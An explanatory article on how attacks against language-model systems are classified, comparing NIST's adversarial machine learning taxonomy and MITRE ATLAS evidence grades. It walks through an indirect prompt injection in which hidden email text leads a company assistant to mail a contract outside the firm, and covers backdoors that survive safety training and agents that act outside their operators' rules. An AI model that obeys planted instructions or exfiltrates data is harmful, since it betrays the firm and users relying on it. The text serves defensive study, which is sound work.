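# AI Cybersecurity: How Attacks on Language-Model Systems Are Classified and How Well Existing Security Frameworks Fit

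## What AI cybersecurity protects

AI cybersecurity protects AI systems from attackers. Most of these systems today run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage word by word. Companies now connect these models to their files, mailboxes and other software. An attacker may want to read the data such a system can access, make it give wrong answers, stop it from working, or use its permissions for something its owner never intended.

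Researchers in adversarial machine learning were studying attacks on AI before chatbots, and had shown, for instance, that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines that field as the study of attacks on the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems. But a language-model product is also ordinary software with ordinary flaws. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, counts the user interface, the databases and the connecting code as parts of the system. It cites a leak of ChatGPT users' names and payment details that came from a problem with an open-source component rather than with the model.

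### Three meanings of "AI security"

AI cybersecurity means protecting AI systems. People often call this "AI security", but they also use that phrase for using AI to attack or defend other systems, and for preventing AI systems from doing harm of their own accord.

Documents about the first job often cover the second as well. Draft guidelines that NIST released in December 2025 cover securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that other people carry out with AI. Only the first of these areas concerns the AI system as a target. The project, later renamed the *Cyber SI Profile*, uses the shorthand "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use this term in place of "AI", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal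 agencies* (2026). Recent American documents on ordinary AI products therefore carry the new label.

The third job is usually called AI safety, and its boundary with security is disputed. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. They give the example of a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, and a checksum (a short number computed from the message) lets Bob notice. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could alter the message and recompute the checksum to match, so Alice also needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two cases need different defences even if the damage to the message is the same.

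*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety from security by scope rather than intent. In its account, safety covers the whole system, including the people around it and the ways they might foreseeably misuse it, while security enforces a boundary set by a policy, often around a single component. The paper interprets the British government's 2025 renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute as an open move from safety to security. Scope helps explain how a product can pass every security check and still do harm. Intent is more practical for classifying attacks, because the test is whether there was an attacker.

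Agents make even that test hard to apply. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a mail program or a web browser. In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers agents that act outside their instructions during training and testing. It introduces the term "control incident" for when an agent, without direction from its operator or any adversary, takes significant actions that break the operator's rules or controls. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

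According to a footnote in the guidance, if an agent misbehaves because an attacker planted instructions in its input, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The classification therefore depends on the cause, which can be hard to establish. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the mail log looks the same whether an outsider's hidden text prompted the message or the model sent it without such prompting. An investigator would need a record of the model's input at the time to tell the two cases apart, and even that might not be enough.

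### One request through a company assistant

An engineering firm might have an assistant that answers questions from internal documents and can send email. Vassilev and colleagues describe much the same arrangement as a typical company set-up, in which the assistant draws on documents, databases and web pages and can take actions such as sending email. An employee might ask the assistant what the firm agreed with its supplier about late deliveries, and ask it to send a summary to the project lead.

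The question goes to the deployment platform, the software around the model. The platform checks who the employee is, then searches the firm's files and picks out a few passages, such as a clause of the contract, meeting minutes and an email from the supplier. These passages are the retrieval data, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The platform then combines them with the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new question. Together these make up the context window, the text the model reads when it produces an answer.

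The base model, which consists of the trained weights and the files that store them, continues that text. It outputs a summary of the contract terms and a request, in a format the platform recognises, to send the summary to the project lead. The platform holds the password for the mail server, so it sends the message. It then adds a confirmation to the context window so that the model can generate a reply telling the employee that the job is done. The training data was used to set the weights and plays no direct part in these steps.

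| Part | In the example | Who controls it | Who else may be able to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text and other material behind the model; any examples the firm used for fine-tuning (further training for its own purposes) | The model's developer; the firm, for its own examples | People whose web pages the developer collects |
| Retrieval data | Contracts, minutes, emails | The firm | Employees with editing rights; outsiders whose emails and files end up in the store |
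| Base model | Weights and the files that hold them | The developer, if the firm rents access; the firm, if it runs a downloaded copy | Anyone who republishes or alters the files before the firm downloads them |
| Deployment platform | Chat window, search, connecting code, mail tool, passwords | The firm and its cloud provider | Authors of the libraries and plug-ins it relies on |

Most of the problems arise from the entries in the last column. Vassilev and colleagues observe that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, and that this is more common with generative AI than with older predictive systems. The firm can inspect its own platform but probably cannot inspect the training data at all. The supplier, who has no account on the firm's network, can still add text to the context window by sending an email.

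The harm malicious text can cause depends on what the platform lets the model do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the firm's assistant could only answer questions, a malicious email in its files might produce a misleading answer. With the mail tool attached, the same email might cause the assistant to send a contract to someone outside the firm.

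### What can fail, and the words for it

Security specialists traditionally sort harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. It fails if the assistant puts salary figures from a personnel file into a message to an outside address. Integrity means that information and behaviour stay correct and free of unauthorised change. It fails if someone alters a document in the store and the assistant then gives the accounts department a fraudster's bank details as the supplier's. Availability means that legitimate users get the service when they need it. A flood of very long requests could use up the firm's computing allowance and leave employees without answers. It could also just run up the bill, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list as a "denial-of-wallet" attack.

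Confidentiality, integrity and availability do not cover everything. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for attackers of generative systems, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. For example, an employee can persuade the assistant to draft a fraudulent letter without disclosing a secret, altering a record or interrupting a service. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add five objectives: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", meaning keeping a model within the user's intent and its own permissions. Agency control clearly matters for an assistant that sends email. Fairness fits less well, since a system can be unfair without an attacker, and such a long list starts to merge the first and third meanings of AI security.

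Four more terms need definitions because writers use them loosely. A weakness is a general type of flaw, such as software that sends messages without checking the recipient. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that an attacker can use, such as version 2 of a mail tool accepting any address. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "vulnerability" for both. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability. An incident is a recorded event in which a system was attacked or failed in real use. The official American definition of an incident, which the October guidance quotes, also includes breaches of security policy and events that only "imminently" threaten a system. The narrower definition is better for judging evidence because it separates real events from laboratory demonstrations.

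### Learned behaviour and written code

When a conventional program has a flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. A language model's behaviour comes instead from training, which uses data to adjust an enormous number of numerical parameters together, and no single parameter holds a rule such as "do not email contracts to strangers". The behaviour also varies between runs because many products pick each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so an attack that fails once may work later with the same input. NIST, NSA and CISA name this nondeterminism among the reasons why established practice needs additions. A developer can train the model further or put filters around it, but Lin and colleagues warn that such fixes may create new weaknesses elsewhere. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic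 of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presented as support for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, whereas most software buyers expect a patch to fix a flaw permanently.

### The main attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness. The names below recur throughout the literature.

- Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the input arrives through content the system reads, such as the supplier's email.
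- A jailbreak is a prompt from the user that gets a model to produce what its developer or owner has forbidden.
- Data poisoning is the planting of material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, perhaps a particular phrase, is present.
- Model poisoning is direct tampering with a model's parameters or training process, for example before the attacker offers the model for others to download.
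- Model extraction is the copying of a model's abilities or parameters by querying it.
- Training-data extraction is the recovery, through queries, of text that a model has memorised.
- Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be a disclosure if the data came from patients with a rare disease.
- Evasion is the alteration of an input so that a model misjudges it, as with the stop sign.
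- Resource exhaustion is the use of floods of requests, or of unusually costly ones, to slow a system or run up its costs.

The classes overlap. Backdoors often result from data poisoning, and an indirect prompt injection may be used to extract the system prompt and then misuse a tool. Many writers also use "poisoning" for false documents in a retrieval store. These documents do not change the model's weights, and the firm can delete them, whereas poisoned training data changes the weights. Anyone counting cases of "poisoning" therefore needs to specify which kind they mean.

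Listing an attack in a classification scheme also doesn't prove that anyone has suffered it. Three published schemes classify attacks on AI systems: NIST's taxonomy, the ATLAS catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, and the ranked list from the software-security group OWASP. They rely on a mixture of experiments, expert opinion and real events. This support can be uneven, as it is for data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call data poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they report several documented cases. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours of conversation with users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. MITRE recorded another case, in which someone submitted doctored samples of a ransomware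 family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the real ransomware.

All of those systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A company assistant whose weights stay fixed after release can't be poisoned that way, so the old incidents are little evidence of whether an attacker could poison the model behind it. Better evidence could come from an experiment on a model of realistic size, a flaw that a vendor has confirmed in a product on sale, or an incident with a known victim. An experiment can show that an attack is possible without showing that any attacker would find it worth the effort. Incident records can understate the threat because they miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported. This leaves open what evidence is enough to call an attack class "established".

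## NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

NIST draws the attack classes in its taxonomy mainly from research papers. Vassilev and colleagues based the current final edition, AI 100-2e2025 (March 2025), on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. It covers the most widely studied and currently effective attacks rather than attempting a full survey, because more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning were posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

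*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier attempt to classify these attacks. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, which now maintains the ATLAS catalogue. NIST replaced that draft in 2023. The guidance has always been voluntary and is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems.

### Five axes and one email

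Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack on five axes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. To illustrate these axes, suppose someone sends the engineering firm an email containing hidden instructions. The firm's assistant retrieves the email while answering a question about late deliveries, follows the instructions, and emails a contract to an outside address.

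The first axis separates predictive AI from generative AI. A predictive system outputs a category or a number, as a spam filter does, while a generative system produces new text, images or other content. The firm's assistant is generative. The distinction depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself, since a generative model can also do predictive work such as judging whether a customer review is favourable. The main attacks on predictive AI are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and the attacker has three possible goals. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse.

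The second axis is the stage at which the attack happens, either training or deployment. For generative models, training includes pre-training on general data and any later fine-tuning. The email arrives during deployment and does not change the model's weights.

The third axis is the attacker's goal. The sender wants the contract, which makes this a privacy compromise. NIST uses "privacy" where security specialists would usually say "confidentiality", so the word also covers the theft of a contract or a model's weights, even if no personal data is involved.

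The fourth axis is the attacker's capabilities. An attacker of a generative system may control training data, control the model's parameters, send queries, or control resources the system reads while it runs. The sender of the email has only the last of these, which NIST calls resource control. This axis can separate attacks that otherwise look alike. For example, a backdoor attack on a predictive system usually requires control at two points, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and then present it to the finished model.

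The fifth axis, knowledge, runs from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system including its defences, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing. The sender probably doesn't know which model the firm uses, so this attack is black-box, though it would be closer to gray-box if the firm had named its supplier in a press release. Researchers study white-box attacks mostly to test how a system would hold up against a worst-case attacker.

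The email is therefore a deployment-time attack on a generative system. Its goal is a privacy compromise, and the sender uses resource control and has black-box knowledge. If the sender rewrites the hidden text so that the assistant gives an employee false bank details, the goal becomes an integrity violation. If the text makes the assistant do a long, pointless task before it answers, the goal becomes an availability breakdown. The other four entries do not change, and the firm would probably make most of the same repairs.

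### Prompt injection under four headings

The 2025 edition has an index that gives each attack class a number. Vassilev and colleagues arrange the generative half under five headings.

| Heading | Attack classes in the index | What could happen at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations | Data poisoning; indirect prompt injection; prompt injection | Employees get no usable answer |
| Integrity violations | Data poisoning; indirect prompt injection; prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; targeted poisoning; misaligned outputs | The assistant misreports a contract |
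| Privacy compromises | Indirect prompt injection; prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; prompt extraction; leaking information from user interactions; training data attacks; data extraction; compromising connected resources | A contract leaves the firm |
| Misuse violations | Prompt injection | An employee obtains a fraudulent letter |
| Supply chain attacks | Model poisoning | The firm downloads a model with a backdoor |

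Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour on particular queries, and prompt extraction steals the system prompt. "Compromising connected resources" means making a system leak data from a mailbox or database it can reach, which is what the email does.

The table has twenty entries but only thirteen different classes. Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under all four goals. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under three, although the text gives the number as "at least three" and the accompanying diagram also places it under misuse. Classes repeat because the table is sorted by goal. A heading such as "privacy" describes what the victim loses, but the attacker may exploit the same weakness under every heading.

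The numbers reduce the problem because a test report can cite NISTAML.018 whatever the attack's consequence was. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides on the new edition, Vassilev (2025) gives such precise references as a reason for the index. He also hopes that companies will build compliance-checking products on the index.

A good argument for sorting attacks by goal is that a system's owner has to decide which losses matter most, and can do that without knowing how any attack works. A hospital may care more about leaked records than about an hour without service, while a public information service may have the opposite priority.

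The supply chain heading does not fit a scheme organized by attackers' goals, because it names a route of attack. A firm that downloads a poisoned model could suffer a leak, a wrong answer or an outage. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning and safety training, so the firm could not rely on further training to remove one. They also cite a model that looked harmless at full numerical precision but became harmful after quantization, a common way of shrinking models to run on cheaper hardware.

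NIST lists only one entry for misuse because it classifies attacks by how they get around a restriction, not by what the restriction is meant to prevent. The same techniques tend to work whether the forbidden output is a fraudulent letter or something much more harmful.

The index also does not fully match the text. Vassilev and colleagues discuss model extraction from generative systems and show it in their diagram, but list it only in the predictive half of the index. They cover data poisoning in the supply chain chapter but index it under availability and integrity. Since June 2025, the publication's web page has also had a notice of an error on one of the index pages. These faults are small for a document of this length, but they matter more if companies automate compliance checks based on it.

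Unlike MITRE's catalogue, the index does not grade the evidence for its entries, and the strength of that evidence varies. For prompt extraction, researchers found that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. All three techniques that the 2025 edition lists for attacking availability through indirect injection come from a single paper by Greshake and colleagues (2023), and Vassilev and colleagues call them proof-of-concept methods. Greshake's group tested them on a commercial search chatbot rather than a toy model, but the taxonomy contains no evidence that an attacker has used them to take a service down.

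### From the 2023 edition to the 2026 draft

The previous edition has 2023 in its name, although NIST published it in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues used the same five axes in that edition. In its summary of the changes for the 2025 edition, NIST mentions the index and a restructured section on generative AI. The 2025 edition also has new sections on agents and benchmarks, and a longer treatment of supply chains.

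A less obvious change in the 2025 edition was to replace the fourth goal, "abuse", with "misuse". In the 2023 edition, abuse meant repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives. Almost any attack fits that description, so the categories overlapped, and false summaries of documents appeared under both integrity and abuse. Misuse is narrower because the attacker has to get around a restriction. Attacks that steer users to fraudulent websites, or that make an email assistant spread malicious messages to a user's contacts, were classified as abuse in 2023 but as integrity violations in 2025. Counts of integrity attacks from the two editions are therefore not comparable.

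The 2025 edition also dropped two items from the generative branch of the taxonomy. One was a subsection in the 2023 edition warning that several common formats for storing models let a file run an attacker's code when someone opens it. The other was "source code control", which the 2023 edition listed among the attacker's capabilities against generative systems. They were probably dropped as out of scope, since such a file attacks ordinary software and does not depend on anything the model has learned. The danger remained, and Vassilev still covered it in the 2025 slides.

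NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next version took almost twenty months. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft under a new number, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them. The 2025 edition covers agents in about half a page and describes security research on them as "still in its early stages", so this is its most outdated part. Vassilev and colleagues also wrote the draft, without Hyrum Anderson, and now use "SI" for AI. The March 2025 edition remains the latest final version until NIST finishes the draft.

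### The limits NIST states

The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks. It excludes errors such as the firm's assistant misreading a contract because the model is inaccurate. It also excludes attacks on the platform around the model that resemble traditional hacking, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. The leak of ChatGPT users' payment details through an open-source component would not be covered either. A company that used the index as a complete checklist would therefore miss much of what can go wrong on a deployment platform. Vassilev and colleagues also do not say how much risk an organisation should accept or how it should choose its protective measures, which they leave to NIST's separate control guidance.

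Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that existing defences are poor. One difficulty is that desirable properties compete. A model tuned for accuracy alone tends to be easier to fool, and one hardened against attack may become less accurate or less fair. They suggest looking for designs on the "Pareto front", meaning those that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Choosing a design off the front is a mistake, but an organisation still has to decide which trade-off to accept among the designs on it.

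Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the output of a computation. A parameter, ε, sets the limit. In the simplest definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more random noise, which makes the output less useful. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61. In the simplest definition, that value would allow a factor of about 330 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The real leakage may be far smaller, because such bounds describe the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing, in which testers attack the system and measure how much information leaks.

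The theoretical limits are harder to get around. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such a proof for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, so a detector doesn't avoid that problem. They also cite a result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 supports a similar conclusion.

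Testing is still useful despite these results. A proof that a harmful prompt exists does not show that an attacker can find it with reasonable effort, and Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release can raise the effort required beyond what many attackers are willing or able to make. But the proofs do mean that a clean test is no guarantee, so a firm that gives its assistant access to contracts still has to plan for the model misbehaving.

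Weak evaluation makes these problems worse. According to Vassilev and colleagues, results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods. Defences often look strong until someone tries a new kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it too, though they admit that this is slow work. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which measures whether text returned by a tool can hijack an agent, use known attacks, so they cannot show how a defence will handle new ones.

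The last difficulty is the scale of the training data. NIST cites an estimate that training a model with 520 billion parameters efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments. No single organisation controls that much text. Many large datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Dataset publishers can counter this by issuing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each item so that developers can detect changes. In the 2023 edition, however, NIST doubted whether this would work for some of the largest datasets. Web pages also change for legitimate reasons, and a hash doesn't show whether a change was malicious.

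### Sorting by stage or by design flaw

NIST's taxonomy is one of many. Moia and colleagues found 81 earlier reviews of language-model security while preparing their own, including one taxonomy with 29 techniques for attacking through prompts alone. They noticed that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Like NIST's, their scheme starts from confidentiality, integrity and availability, but it also gives each threat a severity level and links the threat to types of system, such as chatbots, retrieval systems and agents. This should help a firm with a limited budget, because it can skip threats that its own design rules out.

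Hashemi Natanzi and Tang depart further from NIST. In their June 2026 survey they sort vulnerabilities by where they arise, using eight stages:

- gathering the training data
- pretraining, the first long training run
- further training that shapes how the model responds
- packaging the finished model and distributing it
- retrieval, along with any memory the system keeps
- prompting, when the model reads its input and answers
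- tool use by agents
- running and maintaining the system

A strong argument for sorting problems by location instead of by the attacker's goal is that the location determines which defence can work. Preventing a model from memorising its training data does nothing for a firm whose search tool shows employees files they have no right to see, yet sorting by goal groups both problems together as privacy failures. The word "poisoning" likewise covers both tampering with training data, which the developer has to clean up, and tampering with the firm's own document store.

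For the email with hidden instructions, the firm can look for the failure at three of the eight stages. At the retrieval stage, the platform fetched an outsider's message without marking it as untrusted. At the prompting stage, it put that message into the same context window as the firm's instructions. At the tool stage, the mail program accepted an address that nobody had approved. Different people may be responsible for each stage, and a fix at any one of them might have kept the contract inside the firm.

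The drawback is that a single attack can belong to more than one stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept this and say they deliberately avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive, because real attacks combine several methods. Their scheme repeats entries, as NIST's does, but along a different axis. It still has an advantage for judging evidence. An experiment on training data and an incident involving a false document in a company's files would go in separate stages, so readers are less likely to mistake one for confirmation of the other.

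An older approach starts from the system's design. In January 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, published an architectural risk analysis of large language models. Its researchers looked for design flaws whether or not anyone had attacked them, so their list includes dangers that NIST leaves out. The first danger on the list was that, even without an attacker, models would learn from one another's mistakes as AI-written text spread across the web and into new training data.

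Classifying attacks by design flaw is useful because correcting one flaw can remove a whole family of attacks. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues attribute many weaknesses in language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. That flaw accounts for indirect prompt injection under every goal in the index, so a designer who could remove it would prevent those attacks whatever the attacker's goal. But a list of design flaws doesn't show which ones attackers use. A firm that rents its model also cannot redesign it, so it has to work on the parts it controls, such as which addresses its mail tool will accept.

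## MITRE ATLAS and its grades of evidence

Unlike NIST, MITRE grades the evidence for attacks on AI systems. Since September 2025, it has marked every technique in ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) as feasible, demonstrated or realized. This makes ATLAS the most direct public source for finding out which attacks are established, although its grades need careful reading.

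### A catalogue modelled on ATT&CK

ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer systems. Both catalogues have these parts:

- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as learning about the target or getting stolen data out.
- A technique is a way of achieving that aim. Some techniques divide further into sub-techniques.
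- A mitigation is a measure that prevents a technique or limits its effect.

ATLAS also has case studies, each following one attack from start to finish and naming the technique used at each step. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The two without a match are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in for the target model and practising on it.

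NIST's five axes describe the malicious email to the engineering firm as a single attack, while an analyst using ATLAS would split the attack into steps, each with its own grade of evidence.

| Step | ATLAS entry | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker learns that an AI agent reads the firm's inbox | Active Scanning | Realized |
| Hidden text in the email reaches the model | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
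| The assistant calls its mail tool on the attacker's behalf | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated |
| The contract leaves in an outgoing message | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |

This arrangement helps defenders because they can try to stop the attack at any of the four steps. But no entry covers the whole attack, so nobody can look up how well established the attack is. The grades for the steps can also mislead, because Active Scanning includes searching a network for open ports, which attackers were doing long before AI assistants existed.

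### From 30 techniques to more than 100

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* dates to 23 October 2020. According to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS*, it came out of a partnership with 12 industry and academic research groups. Microsoft and MITRE filled it with attacks they had verified worked against production machine-learning systems. The early case studies included the corruption of the Tay chatbot and the doctored VirusTotal samples.

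MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021. By then, it had imported 14 of the 16 tactics and several techniques from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The table shows how the catalogue has grown since. The 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the February 2026 figures from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, and the May figures from an archived copy of the data in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

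| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – |

Other published totals are hard to compare with these. In August 2026 EC-Council, a training company, gave totals of 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since there were only 101 techniques in May. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for November 2025 and reports that the February 2026 release added more, but LatticeFlow AI also gives 84 for February. Unless MITRE removed as many as it added, one of the two figures is wrong.

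In 2026 MITRE moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced the change and described a new website filter that sorts techniques by grade. Because an entry can now change from month to month, anyone who quotes a grade should also give the release.

### What the three grades cover

MITRE calls the grade "technique maturity" and defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use.

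- **Feasible** means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Membership inference has this grade, as does "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill for AI services.
- **Demonstrated** means that the technique has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in an exercise by a red team (testers who play the part of attackers). Examples are planting false documents in a retrieval store and tampering with what an assistant remembers between conversations.
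- **Realized** means that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident against an AI-enabled system. Examples are hiding malicious code in a model file and altering an input so that a detector misses it.

In the July 2026 release, 37 of the 77 techniques numbered up to AML.T0090 are graded realized, 36 demonstrated and 4 feasible. Their 66 sub-techniques have weaker support, with 20 graded realized, 35 demonstrated and 11 feasible. The proportions for the whole catalogue may differ, because entries with higher numbers are mostly newer and many of them concern agents.

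By these figures, nearly half of the techniques have been used in real life, but most of those are not specific to language models. MITRE also labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. The "Enterprise" label appears on ordinary hacking steps such as phishing and using stolen passwords.

| Systems on the label | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
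| Enterprise only | 15 | 8 | 0 | 23 |
| Predictive AI, alone or with others | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| Generative or agentic AI only | 4 | 19 | 1 | 24 |

About two-thirds of the Enterprise techniques are realized, compared with one-sixth of those that apply only to generative or agentic AI. For these newest systems, ATLAS is mainly a record of what researchers have managed to do. The four realized techniques in the last row are prompt injection, jailbreaks, crafting malicious prompts, and exfiltration through an agent's tools. Crafting a malicious prompt is usually preparation for prompt injection or a jailbreak, so the list contains fewer than four separate attacks.

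### How much "realized" proves

MITRE publishes the grades but does not specify in its definitions who assigns them or what documents that person needs to see. Outsiders can propose techniques and case studies. A grade is therefore best read as MITRE's editorial judgement, which others can check only as far as the public case studies allow.

A single incident is enough for a technique to be graded "realized", even if it was long ago or the attack failed, because the definition requires only that a threat actor "used" the technique. A technique that one attacker tried once in 2016 would qualify. The definition of "demonstrated", by contrast, requires the technique to be effective. The grades also take no account of frequency, so membership inference could be the subject of hundreds of papers and still be graded "feasible".

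The obvious way to check a grade is against the case studies. Not all of them are incidents, although Vectra AI describes them as documenting real-world attacks. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a republished copy of the ATLAS entry, includes one from June 2025 labelled "exercise". Researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled it on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built. They emailed the agent and got it to retrieve private customer data and send it out through its own mail tool. Microsoft fixed the problem, though according to the entry other prompts might still work. This is good evidence that the attack on the engineering firm could succeed. But the exercise had no criminal and no victim, so it supports a grade of demonstrated and nothing higher.

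MITRE does give that grade to indirect prompt injection. The parent technique, prompt injection, is graded realized because a parent never has a lower grade than any of its sub-techniques. A security manager who is worried about indirect injection and looks up only "LLM Prompt Injection" would conclude that criminals have already used it, when the evidence for a real incident concerns users who type malicious prompts themselves. Exfiltration through a model's query interface has the same problem. MITRE grades the technique and its sub-technique for copying a model as realized, but grades the two sub-techniques for recovering information about training data as only feasible.

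Each technique also has only one grade, which covers every kind of system on its label. Training Data Poisoning, for example, is graded "realized", and its label includes predictive, generative and agentic AI. If that grade is based on old cases such as Tay and VirusTotal, it is weak evidence about current language models.

Some grades are difficult to reconcile with the definitions:

- *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing* is feasible, the grade for research results. Yet MITRE's own description cites a string of apparent frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. MITRE may have withheld the top grade because the target was a person and not an AI system, but it treats ordinary phishing as realized.
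- *Extract LLM System Prompt* is feasible, while *Discover LLM System Information: System Prompt* is demonstrated. Both describe getting a model to reveal its standing instructions. The first treats the instructions as valuable property and the second as help in planning a further attack, so the difference is in the attacker's purpose and not in whether the method works.
- *Consumer Hardware*, which means that the attacker acquires an ordinary computer, is realized. The grade is correct, but it adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of attacks on AI.

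The grades are still useful despite these oddities. A realized grade on a narrow sub-technique is strong evidence if the case study behind it describes a real incident on the same kind of system. Malicious code in model files and model copying through queries probably meet that standard. Indirect prompt injection has been demonstrated convincingly but doesn't meet it in the July data, though some attacks may have gone unreported.

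### New attacks and finer divisions

Much of the recent growth concerns agents. The September 2025 release added 15 entries on them, which MITRE developed with Zenity. Vectra AI counts these as 14 techniques, but MITRE lists seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Ten months later, only one of the 15, exfiltration through an agent's tools, was graded as realized. Elsewhere in the catalogue, MITRE reports that attackers stole private data through a malicious tool that users had connected to their own agents. The other 14 were still graded as demonstrated, so researchers wrote most of these entries before there was an incident to record.

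Zenity also contributed to five techniques in the first update of 2026. One of them, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages that lure a browsing agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code. Zenity calls this a new class of attack and illustrates it with a hypothetical company. But since April 2025 ATLAS had included an entry on agents that pick up malicious instructions while fetching web pages. The underlying weakness is the same, though Clickbait adds buttons and visual cues, which may matter to someone designing a browser.

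Another of the five, AI Service API, came out of a case study on the SesameOp malware. The malware's operators used an OpenAI service, which was not their target, as a hidden channel for sending commands to it.

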